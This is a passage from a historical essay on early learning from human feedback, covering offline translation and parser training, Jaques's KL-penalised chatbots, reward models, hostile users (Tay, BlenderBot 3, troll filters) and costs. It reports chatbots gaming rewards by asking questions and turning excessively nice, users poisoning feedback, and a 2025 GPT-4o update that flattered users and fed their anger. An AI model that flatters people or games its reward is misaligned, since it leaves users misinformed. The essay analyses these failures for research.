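|---|---|---|
| Self-normalised | +0.67 | +0.58 |
| With a reward model | +1.41 | +2.04 |
| With a reward model, weight adjusted | +2.02 | +2.09 |

Tuning the same system on human translations of the talks raised the score by 2.82 points, so the best method achieved more than two thirds of that gain using a log without exploration. Exploration made a statistically significant difference only in the middle row. Lawrence and colleagues concluded that logging only top choices is acceptable.

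They suggest that the log contained some exploration by accident, because a system translates the same word differently depending on the words around it. It might translate "Hauptstadt" as "capital" in one sentence and "main city" in another, and the ratings of those sentences would show which works better. Across 122,000 sentences, the system produces many variants of common phrases without deliberate experimentation. This should help less with a small log or with rare phrases.

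The reward model mattered more than exploration. It was a crude set of ten decision trees, and its prediction for a single translation was wrong by about 15 BLEU points on average. Adding it still at least doubled the gain on the TED talks. It helped much less on a second task, translating French news, where it raised the gain from 0.94 to at most 1.13 points.

One reason for working offline was to check a new system before release, but logs were less useful for this. The same study used 10,000 randomly chosen translations and their scores to estimate how well a different system would do on the talks. The estimates were 4 to 8 BLEU points too high, depending on the method, so a company relying on them couldn't have detected a two-point improvement.

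### Questions about a map

In *Improving a Neural Semantic Parser by Counterfactual Learning from Human Bandit Feedback*, Lawrence and Riezler (2018) then tried the approach on a neural network with feedback from real people. Their system turns English questions into database queries for OpenStreetMap, a map of the world made by volunteers. Few people can write such queries, and checking the answers is often no easier. For example, the map lists 951 hotels in Paris, so someone who asks how many there are can't tell whether the system's number is right.

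The researchers therefore converted each query into a short list of plain statements, such as which town it searched and what kind of place it looked for, and users marked each statement as right or wrong. Nine users checked 995 queries, one for each question, in an average of 16.4 seconds each. A program then matched each mark to the corresponding words in the query. If a user approved the town but rejected the kind of place, the system could learn from both judgments, whereas a single mark for the whole query would have treated all of it as wrong.

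Self-normalisation was awkward with a neural network, because the divisor covers the whole log, while networks train on small batches. Lawrence and Riezler calculated the divisor with a slightly older copy of the network and updated it four times in each pass through the data. They also repeated the experiment with 22,765 questions and simulated feedback, comparing each word with the correct query. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of questions that the system got right with the share of its answers that were right:

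| Training after the starting model | 995 human-checked queries | 22,765 simulated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.45 | 57.45 |
| Imitating the fully correct queries | 57.79 | 63.22 |
| Deterministic propensity matching | 58.04 | 61.80 |
| Separate rewards for each word | 58.11 | 63.85 |
| Separate rewards, self-normalised | 58.44 | 64.41 |

So a neural network learned from real people's feedback in a log collected without exploration. Most of the corrections involved the map's labels for kinds of places. For example, when asked for the closest florist in Manchester, the starting model searched for land used for retail, while the trained model searched for florists.

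The human feedback raised the score by only one point. The same method gained seven points with the larger log of simulated feedback, but imitating the correct queries, which made up about 46% of that log, accounted for almost six of them. The special objectives for learning from logs added a little over a point in the large experiment and less in the small one. The size of the log made far more difference than the method of learning from it, although the simulated feedback was also free of human mistakes.

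### The KL penalty before chatbots

In dialogue, Natasha Jaques's group at MIT trained chatbots on logged conversations. To keep the chatbots from producing nonsense, the group used a penalty that Jaques had earlier developed for music.

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) started with a recurrent network trained to write melodies by predicting the next note. Its melodies wandered, so the team trained it further with rewards for following rules of music theory. Following the rules isn't enough to make a good tune, and a network trained only to follow them can lose what it learned from real music. The team therefore kept a frozen copy of the original network and penalised the new one for diverging from it, using the same kind of KL penalty that InstructGPT later used. Listeners found the resulting melodies more pleasing than the original network's. The team also used the method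 to generate molecules that might work as drugs. Jaques explained on Talk RL that a model rewarded only for molecules that are easy to make would produce long carbon chains, which are useless as medicine.

The mathematics came from a branch of control theory that penalizes an agent for departing from its default behaviour. Jaques and colleagues applied it to deep networks that generate sequences. They noted that earlier work on text, including Ranzato's, also began with a model trained on human examples but then let reinforcement learning overwrite it. Overwriting the model makes sense if the reward is exactly what the researchers want, which is how translation researchers treated BLEU when they trained on it. The penalty is useful when nobody fully trusts the reward, as is usually the case with rewards based on human reactions.

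### Chatbots trained on logged conversations

The MIT group put more than 40 chatbots online and recorded people's conversations with them. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) used 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's reply. *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (Jaques, Shen and colleagues, 2020) had 45,179 pairs after removing profanity and invalid messages.

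Users could vote replies up or down, but the researchers were more interested in signals users gave unintentionally. One was how positive the user's next message was, as estimated by a program. Others included laughter, which the 2019 study measured by counting each "ha", and how similar the chatbot's reply was to what the user had written. Some rewards depended only on the chatbot's own behaviour, such as asking questions or not repeating itself. For the second study, the group calculated 30 possible rewards and kept the eight that were higher for replies with upvotes. Conversation length didn't pass this test, although other researchers had treated it as a sign of interest.

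The group trained the chatbots with Q-learning, a method that estimates the total future reward of each possible next word. If s is the conversation so far, a the next word, r the immediate reward and s′ the conversation with that word added, the estimate should satisfy

Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where γ makes later rewards count for less and the maximum runs over all possible next words a′. The chatbots had a vocabulary of 20,000 words. Suppose all of them are in fact worth 0, but the estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of 20,000 such estimates will be around 4, so the formula reports a large future reward where there is none. A chatbot that could explore would say the overrated word, get a poor reaction and correct its estimate. One that learns from a fixed log never finds out, and the mistake spreads to the estimates for earlier words.

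Jaques's group countered this with deliberately pessimistic estimates. They ran the network several times, each time with a different random part switched off, and used the lowest result. For a word that is common in the log, the runs might give 1.9, 2.0 and 2.1, so its value would be 1.9. For a rare word, they might give 0.5, 2.0 and 3.5, so its value would be only 0.5. The KL penalty added further protection by lowering the reward for words that were unlikely under the original language model.

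Without the penalty, the chatbots asked a question in every reply because questions earned a reward. They also made each reply as long as possible and produced sentences such as "where did you say to me?" The penalty kept their English mostly recognisable.

In the 2020 study, 80 people recruited through Mechanical Turk talked to each chatbot for at least six turns and rated it from one to seven on quality, fluency, diversity, relevance and empathy. They gave 600 sets of ratings. Batch-constrained Q-learning, the main rival method, chooses only from words that a model of realistic language generates.

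| Chatbot | Sum of the five ratings | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.03 | 4.05 |
| Q-learning | 8.70 | 1.15 |
| Q-learning, pessimistic | 9.38 | 1.60 |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 10.17 | 3.22 |
| Q-learning with KL penalty | 12.18 | 2.65 |
| Variant with softer maximum and KL penalty | 11.30 | 2.30 |

This was a large improvement over other offline methods, as Jaques and colleagues say, but people still preferred the starting model, which had learned nothing from the conversations, to every chatbot in the table that had been trained on them. Training had increased what the rewards measured, since people laughed more and wrote more positive messages when talking to the chatbots with the KL penalty, but they didn't think these chatbots were better. The 2019 study had found the same thing, but reported it only in a footnote.

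The chatbots had become excessively nice. One answered "hey, what's up?" by hoping that the user had a great day and wishing them the best. Jaques later joked on Talk RL that it was "the most Canadian dialogue agent you could train". She said the chatbots had settled on a few cheerful phrases that were well received in the log, because the group had little data and reinforcement learning looks for the single best strategy. The chatbots' low diversity scores support her explanation.

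Both studies also concluded that implicit signals work better than votes, because users seldom voted. Their results only partly support this. In 2019, a chatbot trained only on users' sentiment beat one trained only on votes, scoring 15.4 to 13.0 on the sum of the five ratings. In 2020, the chatbot trained on votes scored 14.5 and the one trained on sentiment 14.4, with margins of error of about two points. The best of these single-reward chatbots, at 15.5, was trained only to avoid repeating itself, a reward that didn't depend on users.

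### What a reward model adds

A log soon becomes less useful for training because the new system starts to produce outputs that differ from the logged ones and have no ratings. A reward model trained on the log can score these new outputs, so even a small log can provide unlimited approximate feedback. The Heidelberg translation system of Kreutzer and colleagues scored 27.0 BLEU at the start, 27.5 after training directly on the logged ratings, 28.1 with a reward model and 32.5 with unlimited simulated rewards.

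Direct training still scored 27.5 when the ratings were perfectly consistent, so the log's main weakness was probably its small size. With the reward model, the system could produce five new translations of a sentence and get a score for each. These scores correlated only weakly (−0.22) with the amount of editing a translation needed to match a human one. Training on them still improved the system twice as much as training on the log alone, although the reward model had also learned from simulated ratings of other translations. Most of the gap to the system trained with unlimited simulated rewards remained, and a much better reward model might have closed roughly that remaining gap.

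Jaques has made a similar point about her own work. She said on Talk RL that in 2019 she used human reactions to particular outputs and had no "generalizable reward model" that could be applied to others. She thinks OpenAI's approach seems to scale well "because you can sample it so many times". Her log held 45,179 exchanges, while InstructGPT's labellers ranked answers to 33,000 prompts. But OpenAI's reward model then scored 256,000 new answers, whereas a user's laughter applied only to the reply that caused it. A program can check any text for repetition or questions, so Jaques could have scored new replies on those, but her chatbots had exploited the reward for questions more blatantly than any other.

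If the missing reward model was the problem, offline learning itself was not. OpenAI's reward models also learned from fixed collections of judgments in the second summarisation project and in InstructGPT. Jaques points out that the summaries OpenAI's labellers compared came from several models and from people, so much of the feedback was not about the system being trained. All the dangers of updating a live product that Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence described still applied, and OpenAI avoided them by letting the policy try out outputs that the reward model scored. But instead of collecting feedback on a single output per input, OpenAI paid labellers to compare several answers to the same prompt, which customers of a translation service would have been unlikely to do.

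Translation researchers did have reward models by 2018. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler used one in 2017, and the eBay and Heidelberg projects each trained one on human ratings. In 2020, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence recommended learning a reward model first and then using it to provide "unlimited learned feedback". So having a reward model can't have been enough to make this work the method behind AI assistants.

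The two reward models trained on human ratings failed for different reasons. eBay's had 62,470 rated titles but could barely predict customers' ratings. When Kreutzer and colleagues trained the same kind of network on 60,000 BLEU scores, its predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the real scores, which suggests that the problem was eBay's ratings rather than the network. Heidelberg's ratings were meaningful but few. OpenAI's second summarisation project and InstructGPT had judgments that were both plentiful and meaningful. OpenAI also built its reward models from large pretrained language models, which had learned a great deal about text before they were trained on any judgments.

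A weak reward model also limits how far training can go. Kreutzer and colleagues kept the Heidelberg system's new translations close to its first choice because the reward model was unreliable on unusual translations. OpenAI's KL penalty serves the same purpose, but with a better reward model the policy can move further from its starting point before the scores become misleading. But Jaques notes that OpenAI's reward models agreed with people only about 70 to 80% of the time, and that training against one for too long eventually makes the outputs worse. At that point people have to judge new outputs, so even the successful method needed a steady supply of raters.

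## Users could mislead systems that learned from them

The cheapest raters are people who already use a product, but some may want it to misbehave. Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence warned in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* that users' feedback can be hostile, inappropriate or unrepresentative. Their example was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016 and took offline within about a day.

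The risk of users misleading these systems could explain much of why early feedback learning did not become the method behind AI assistants. Free ratings from the public were one of its main attractions, but anyone who can use a public system can also give it bad feedback. A company would risk a sudden scandal for replies that improved slightly over months. If companies refused to learn from their users for this reason, researchers lost the data that had made the method look cheap.

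### What is known about Tay

Microsoft built the chatbot Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. The company already ran a chatbot called XiaoIce in China, with some 40 million users, and wanted to see whether something similar would work in a very different culture. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft's Peter Lee wrote that the company had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested Tay. Within 24 hours of Tay's launch, "a coordinated attack by a subset of people exploited a vulnerability", and Tay posted offensive words and images.

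Press reports described this as users teaching a machine to be racist. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quoted Tay's website as promising that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Lee also wrote that Microsoft had expected Tay to improve through contact with more people, but did not explain how Tay learned or what the vulnerability was. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* quoted a spokesperson who blamed users for abusing Tay's "commenting skills". The article describes Tay as first parroting people and then producing offensive remarks of its own.

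Tay's later remarks might have come from training on users' messages, or only from the conversations it was having at the time, since a chatbot can repeat what people say without learning from it. None of these accounts mentions ratings or reinforcement learning, so Tay is weak evidence about what happens to a system that learns from ratings. It does show that strangers will attack a public chatbot, but Lee described the experience with XiaoIce as a great one, so an attack was not inevitable.

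### Hostile, careless and sincere ratings

Feedback can be bad without anyone meaning harm. Suppose a reply is either good (R = 1) or bad (R = 0), and users vote 1 or 0 on it. If a share h of the users are hostile and always vote the wrong way, the average vote is

(1 − h) · R + h · (1 − R) = h + (1 − 2h) · R

If honest users rate good replies 1 and bad ones 0, and the 10% of users who are hostile do the opposite, good replies average 0.9 and bad ones 0.1. The gap between them shrinks from 1 to 0.8, but the system can still learn from it. The gap disappears when half the users are hostile and reverses when more than half are. Hostile users will rarely be a majority across a whole product, but a coordinated group could outnumber everyone else on a subject that few other people discuss.

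Careless users do less damage. If a share c of users vote at random, the average vote is (1 − c) · R + c/2, so the gap shrinks to 1 − c but never reverses.

Sincere users can also mislead a system, because they may prefer worse answers. Suppose 80% of users approve when a chatbot praises their business plan and 60% approve when it points out a serious flaw. A system trained on these votes would learn to praise flawed plans. Collecting more votes wouldn't fix this, and neither would removing hostile and careless users, because the remaining users vote the same way.

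### Careless callers

Su, Gašić and colleagues at Cambridge dealt with careless answers from users in *On-line Active Reward Learning for Policy Optimisation in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016). Their system gave information about some 150 local restaurants by telephone. It earned 20 points for a successful call and lost one for each turn, so a six-turn call scored 14 points if it succeeded and −6 if it failed. To find out whether a call had succeeded, the system asked the caller, "Did you find all the information you were looking for?" A wrong answer changed the reward by 20 points.

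The callers were paid workers from Mechanical Turk with set tasks, such as finding an expensive restaurant that served English food and getting its phone number and address. They had no obvious reason to sabotage the system, but they sometimes forgot to ask for the address and still reported success.

Because the researchers had set the tasks, they could check the callers' answers. An earlier Cambridge method discarded every call in which the caller and the check disagreed, so researchers had to collect about 700 calls to get 500 usable ones. This method would not work with real customers, because only the customers know what they wanted.

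Su and colleagues instead trained a reward model while the calls were coming in. It was a Gaussian process, a statistical model that expects similar calls to have similar outcomes and keeps track of its own uncertainty. It also allows for noise in the ratings, so one odd answer has limited influence. The predicted probability of success is

Φ( μ / √(1 + σ²) )

where μ is the model's estimate on an unlimited scale, σ is its uncertainty and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. After the first 50 calls, the system asked for a rating only if this probability was between 15% and 85%. With an estimate of 1.5 and an uncertainty of 0.5, the probability is 91% and the system doesn't ask. With the same estimate and an uncertainty of 2, the probability is 75%, so it does.

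The system asked for a rating in only about 150 of 850 calls. From the 500th to the 850th call, its callers reported success 90.9% of the time, compared with 87.1% for a system that treated every rating as correct. The two had been practically equal between the 400th and 500th calls.

The final measure of success was again the callers' own reports, which weakens the evidence. The reward model also identified only about half of the 204 calls that callers considered failures and that it had scored without requesting a rating. Still, by 2016 a university group had found a way to learn from careless users with fewer ratings than before.

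### Scores from Alexa users

The Alexa Prize, a university competition that Amazon announced in 2016, gave researchers a large public audience, which they rarely had. Teams built chatbots that people could talk to through Amazon's speakers. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (Serban, Sankar and colleagues, 2017) describes the Montreal entry, which combined 22 programs that each proposed a reply with a scoring model that chose among them.

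To train the scoring model, the team showed Mechanical Turk workers a conversation with four possible replies and asked them to score each reply from 1 to 5. The team collected 199,678 scores. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.40 with scores it was not trained on.

The workers tended to overrate generic replies that would fit almost any conversation. They were judging one turn at a time, and a reply that can be acceptable once becomes tiresome when a chatbot keeps using it. The workers were probably sincere, but the question they were asked didn't measure what the team wanted. The researchers corrected some scores by hand, for example by lowering every 5 to a 4 for the four programs whose replies were mostly generic.

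Alexa users could also score a whole conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended. The team collected 4,340 scored conversations and trained a second reward model on three quarters of them. The model's predictions for the rest had a correlation of only 0.19 with users' scores. Its average squared error was 0.96, barely better than the 0.99 from guessing the average score every time.

Serban and colleagues blamed the small number of conversations and the many factors other than the replies that affected scores. One misunderstanding at the end could ruin the score of a good conversation. The smart speaker often got people's words wrong. Some users expected games, some were children, and some were perhaps in a bad mood. Many left no score at all. Serban and colleagues don't list deliberate sabotage as a reason, even though their chatbot was public and launched a year after Tay.

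In the first live test, in summer 2017, about 200 Alexa users scored each of six methods of choosing replies. Each method's average score has a margin of error of about 0.2.

| How the system chose replies | Average score |
|---|---|
| Hand-written rule | 2.86 |
| Trained on workers' scores | 2.80 |
| Then trained with a reward model of Alexa users' scores | 2.74 |
| Then trained with REINFORCE on Alexa users' scores | 2.86 |
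| Then trained with REINFORCE and the Alexa reward model | 2.84 |
| Then trained with Q-learning in simulated conversations | 3.15 |

Only the last method did better than the hand-written rule. It trained the system on simulated conversations, with rewards from the scoring model that the team had built from the paid workers' scores. The assistant recipe uses a reward model in a similar way. The workers' scores alone did not improve on the rule, so the simulated practice seems to have mattered too.

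### A "deployed" chatbot without the public

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) proposed a more ambitious way to learn from users. Its chatbot estimated from each message whether the person was satisfied. If the person seemed satisfied, the chatbot stored the message as an example of what to say in such a conversation. If not, it replied, "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and later trained to predict the person's answer.

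The researchers tested whether the chatbot could pick the real next message in a conversation from 20 candidates. With 20,000 examples from conversations between people, its accuracy was 30.3%. Adding 60,000 stored messages and 60,000 answers to its question raised accuracy to 39.7%. When it started with all 131,000 available examples, the same additions raised accuracy only from 44.7% to 46.3%.

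The chatbot improved when it learned from what people wrote, but imitating its own well-received replies made it worse. When the researchers added those replies to the training of a version with 20,000 examples, accuracy fell from 30.3% to 22.7%. Training on 20,000 answers to the chatbot's question helped about as much as training on 60,000 stored messages. In a sample of 200 answers, about half were sentences the chatbot could have used word for word, while others were instructions such as "tell me what your favorite breakfast food is".

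Hancock and colleagues did not filter their data, and found afterwards that some people had misunderstood the instructions, given poor answers or used the chatbot as a search tool. Learning still worked, which again suggests that a system can tolerate a fair amount of carelessness from users.

But the users in this "deployment" were paid crowdworkers with instructions to chat naturally, so the experiment provides little evidence about hostile users, whom the design might have handled badly. The chatbot could classify someone who enjoys insulting it as a satisfied user and store the insults as examples to imitate.

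### BlenderBot 3 and the public

*BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes a chatbot with 175 billion parameters that Meta released in 2022 on a website open to adults in the United States. Users could give any reply a thumbs up or thumbs down, and after a thumbs down the site asked them why. Meta planned to train later versions on this feedback in large batches, and it never updated the chatbot while people were talking to it.

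Users rated about 7% of the large model's replies, liking 4% and disliking 3%. To check such ratings, the researchers asked crowdworkers to judge replies that users of a smaller version had rated, with three workers per reply. The workers agreed with 70% of the likes and 79% of the dislikes. A reply counted as disliked if any one worker disliked it, so agreement was lower for likes and higher for dislikes than it would have been under a majority vote. Even so, the users' ratings clearly contained some information about quality, unlike eBay customers' star ratings.

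The users' messages were a bigger problem. Crowdworkers considered 31% of them poor. They found 42% of those, or about 13% of all the messages, rude or inappropriate. They found none of the smaller chatbot's replies rude. People who wrote one unsafe message were more likely than others to write another.

The version that Meta released had learned from crowdworkers' feedback, not the public's. In one experiment, their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings raised the share of good replies from a 3-billion-parameter chatbot from 49.3% to 55.5%. The share rose to 59.1% when workers also corrected the chatbot's searches and other intermediate steps.

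Shuster and colleagues accepted that some users would try to teach a chatbot abuse, misinformation or faulty reasoning, and that no filter would catch all of it. They still argued for learning from the public, because paid feedback is expensive and may not reflect what ordinary users want.

### Separating helpers from trolls

A companion study, *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022), tested such filters. The researchers used labels from simulated users to train a program to recognise unsafe messages. The messages came from an earlier project with crowdworkers. Each training set had 200 messages, about ten per user, and in most experiments half the users were trolls.

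Every filter that removed labels first trained a model on part of the data and used it to predict the labels of the rest. One removed every label that disagreed with the prediction. Another first removed all the data from users whose labels disagreed too often, then removed the remaining doubtful labels. The table shows how often the finished program was wrong about new messages. The last column is a best case, in which the researchers removed exactly the labels they knew to be false.

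| Half the users are | No filter | Filter by label | Filter by user and label | False labels removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful, like the rest | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Hostile, giving 80% wrong labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Careless, giving 80% random labels | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Sending only subtle abuse, labelled safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

The program made about twice as many errors with hostile users as with careless ones. The hostile users made up half the group and gave wrong labels 80% of the time, so 40% of all the labels were wrong. The careless users gave random labels instead, which are right half the time, so only 20% of all the labels were wrong. In both cases, the better filter removed most of the damage.

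Trolls tend to give bad labels repeatedly, so it helps to look at a user's whole record. A third filter gave each label a trust score based partly on the same user's other labels. If the label's own score and the average for the user's other labels count equally, a doubtful label that scores 0.6 on its own rises to 0.75 when the others average 0.9, and falls to 0.4 when they average 0.2.

The filters failed against users who sent only subtle abuse and labelled it safe, and most of the filters made the results worse. Every example of such abuse in the data had the wrong label, so the model that checked the labels had no correct examples to learn from. False facts would probably be hard to catch for the same reason. A filter that relies on a model's predictions can detect a false claim only if something else the model has learned counts against it.

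Ju and colleagues also tried two filters on 527 messages from BlenderBot 3's public users. The filter that considered a user's other messages again worked better than the one that judged each message alone. However, the test measured how well the filters found poor messages, since the data contained no ratings that could be true or false. The result supports the idea that trolls are consistent but doesn't show how well a filter would protect a chatbot that learns from their votes.

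### Paying people to judge

OpenAI avoided most of this by having InstructGPT's customers supply prompts and contractors rank the answers. A hostile customer could send an abusive request but had no part in ranking the answers. OpenAI had screened the contractors, who risked losing their wages if they ranked dishonestly.

Paid raters also make mistakes. OpenAI paid the labellers in its first summarisation project, and they still rewarded models for copying. But researchers can talk to paid raters who misunderstand a task and rewrite the instructions, which they can hardly do with anonymous members of the public.

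Academic researchers used this solution too. The Cambridge, Montreal and Facebook projects used crowdworkers, and the Heidelberg translation study used students. These projects had far less money for it than OpenAI, but hostile users don't explain why their work differed from OpenAI's.

### When ChatGPT's users voted for flattery

OpenAI later trained ChatGPT on ratings from the public, and the chatbot's behavior got worse without any attack. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made the chatbot flatter users, endorse their doubts, feed their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28.

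OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its reinforcement learning combines several reward signals with different weights. The update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

A small example shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.6 on users' approval, while a flattering one scores 0.8 and 0.9. If approval has a weight of w and the main signal 1 − w, the honest answer leads by

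0.2 · (1 − w) − 0.3 · w = 0.2 − 0.5 · w

Training favours the honest answer when approval has a weight below 40%, and flattery when the weight is higher. The same signal can therefore be useful at one weight and harmful at another.

OpenAI said that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, which the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces, it admitted that "we focused too much on short-term feedback". But its account does not prove that the thumbs data caused the problem. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added more recent data, and OpenAI published no comparison with a version trained without the thumbs data. It called its explanation an early assessment.

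OpenAI's checks before release did not correct for this preference either. The company tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update because of the positive signals from users. A company that uses approval both to train a model and to decide whether to release it can easily miss the flaws in approval as a measure.

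Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, took the company's account to mean that it had never before used thumbs data as an additional reward. In a comment quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Lowe called any use of such data "risky", because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. In its first statement, OpenAI had mentioned thumbs feedback as one way it teaches its models, so it is not entirely clear how new the practice was.

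None of the troll filters would have helped here, because people who enjoy a compliment and press thumbs up are neither hostile nor careless. Years earlier, training on people's reactions had similarly made Jaques's chatbots excessively nice. Training on approval rewards anything that wins approval, which can include misleading the person who gives it. Someone praised for a bad plan may leave happier but worse informed, and their vote will show only that they were happy. A paid rater who reads the same conversation has less reason to be swayed by the compliment, because it is meant for someone else.

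### Did hostile users stop the academic work?

The timing suggests that the risk of manipulation didn't stop this research. Most of the translation and dialogue studies appeared after users manipulated Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, as did the Alexa Prize chatbots, which Amazon offered to its own customers. Most academic experiments never had a large public user base that could attack them. Nguyen and colleagues simulated their ratings, and others recruited students or crowdworkers, so trolls can't explain why their gains were modest.

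Ratings from real customers were nearly useless for training in the two projects that had them, at eBay and on Alexa, but neither project traced this to sabotage.

Fear of hostile users shaped how companies worked. It was one reason to train on stored logs and test a system before release, and six years after Tay, Meta still released BlenderBot 3 without training it on the public's feedback. Some companies may also have dropped plans that the research literature never recorded. That might have deprived academics of data, but it could not have prevented companies from building an assistant. Users were just as hostile that same year, and OpenAI built one from judgments it paid people to make.

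The larger effect was to raise costs, because the safest way to keep hostile users out was to pay for every judgment instead of collecting free ones. This favoured whoever could afford the most judgments.

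## Universities lacked the data, computing power and staff

OpenAI paid for more human judgments than most university groups could afford, and it had larger models, more machines and more engineers. Translation researchers may have had the right idea but tested it at a scale where it could produce only small gains.

### Students and contractors

The contrast is clearest between the Heidelberg translation study by Kreutzer and colleagues and OpenAI's two summarisation projects, by Ziegler and colleagues and then by Stiennon and colleagues.

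| | Heidelberg, 2018 | OpenAI, 2019 | OpenAI, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments | Ratings of 800 translations, comparisons of 400 pairs | 60,000 choices for each kind of summary | 64,832 comparisons |
| Judges | 30 students | Workers from Scale AI | Labellers whom OpenAI trained |
| Model | Small recurrent network | 774 million parameters | Up to 6.7 billion parameters |
| Text behind the starting model | 5.9 million sentence pairs | A large collection of web pages | 200–300 billion tokens |

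Assuming 30 words per sentence, the Heidelberg system learned from about 180 million words of English, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used in 2020. A German research grant and a university internship programme supported the Heidelberg work, and one of its three authors was an intern.

Memory was also a constraint. Kreutzer and colleagues had to cut the number of sentences per training step from 60 to 20 to fit five sample translations of each sentence in memory during reinforcement learning.

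OpenAI's method needed far more memory because it used four networks: the policy, the starting model for the KL penalty, the reward model, and a value network that predicts the reward. Training a network at the precision OpenAI used takes about 16 bytes per parameter: 4 for the parameter, 4 for its gradient and 8 for the optimiser's running averages. For 6.7 billion parameters, that is 107 gigabytes. The policy and value network each needed this much, and the two frozen networks needed at least 13 gigabytes each, for a total of about 240 gigabytes. The largest graphics processors (GPUs) of the time held 32 or 40 gigabytes, so a lab needed at least six of them before it could process any posts.

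OpenAI also had more staff. Stiennon and colleagues built their own website for collecting comparisons, and they thank coworkers for pretraining the models, running the computing infrastructure and writing fast GPU code. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano explains that the 2019 project needed "significant infrastructure" because it ran alongside GPT-2's development, and says his schedule was about 2.5 times too optimistic.

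Some of this engineering was avoidable. The 2019 summarisation system collected labels, retrained the reward model and trained the policy at the same time. It kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for labellers and retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. A bug in any part stopped the whole system, and the team often had to switch to a simpler offline version to find it. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that collecting labels in batches would be better, and the 2020 project did this. A university group that started with batches could have avoided building the hardest part of the software.

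### What a university could have afforded

Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter summarisation model took about 320 GPU-days. One machine with eight GPUs could do that in 40 days. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, the run would cost about $23,000.

The labels took "thousands of labeler hours". At 3,000 hours and $20 an hour, they would have cost $60,000. These prices are guesses that exclude failed runs and the researchers' own time. Stiennon and colleagues tried at least seven learning rates for their reward models, and between three and ten random starting points. Because of the expense, they also skipped a useful experiment that would have spent the same effort on collecting human-written summaries. A well-funded research group could still have paid for such a project, but a doctoral student could not.

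The starting model was a different matter. A common estimate of the arithmetic needed for pretraining is six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 6.7 billion × 250 billion ≈ 10^22 operations

A GPU of that period might have sustained 30 trillion operations per second. At that rate, pretraining would have taken nearly 4,000 GPU-days, about twelve times as many as the reinforcement learning run. The gap between pretraining and the later stages was even wider for InstructGPT.

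A group could avoid this cost by downloading a pretrained model, and by late 2019 OpenAI had released the weights (trained parameters) of GPT-2. It also published code for the 2019 project, though only for a 124-million-parameter model, and in 2020 it released all 64,832 summary comparisons. After that, a university could have studied learning from human feedback on summaries without paying labellers. But OpenAI did not release the weights of GPT-3, which was much more capable than GPT-2.

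### More labels or a better model?

Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 labeled comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on unseen comparisons by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8.

Increasing the number of comparisons from 8,000 to 64,000, which is three doublings, adds about 3 points, while increasing model size from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, a little over six doublings, adds about 11. Labels may matter more when there are only 800 of them, a tenth of the smallest number the experiment tested. All the models were also pretrained, so the larger ones brought more knowledge of language.

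Pretrained models needed few labels for simple tasks. In the story-writing experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, labellers preferred models trained on 5,000 labels almost as often as models trained on 20,000. The models with fewer labels won 48% of comparisons for happy stories and 47% for vividly descriptive ones.

Some early projects had more judgments than OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project. The Montreal team in the Alexa Prize had about three times as many, and eBay had more than twice as many. Neither project produced anything like an assistant, partly because of what the judgments measured. So a shortage of judgments cannot have been the only obstacle, even if it was a serious one at Heidelberg.

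### What Google did with its resources

Google had its own chips, a translation service with a huge audience and enough money to hire raters. If those resources had been sufficient, it should have been the first to build AI assistants with feedback learning.

In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) tried to improve translation with reinforcement learning. They trained an English–French system on 36 million sentence pairs, using 96 GPUs for about six days. They then trained it with policy gradients for another three days, drawing 15 translations of each sentence to estimate the baseline. If all 96 GPUs were still in use, this stage took 288 GPU-days, close to OpenAI's figure four years later, though Google's chips were much slower.

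The reward was an automatic score based on a reference translation. Google also had bilingual people compare translations and score them from 0 to 6, but only to evaluate the finished systems. Both systems in the table combine eight models:

| English–French system | BLEU | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| After reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
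| Human translations | – | 4.82 |

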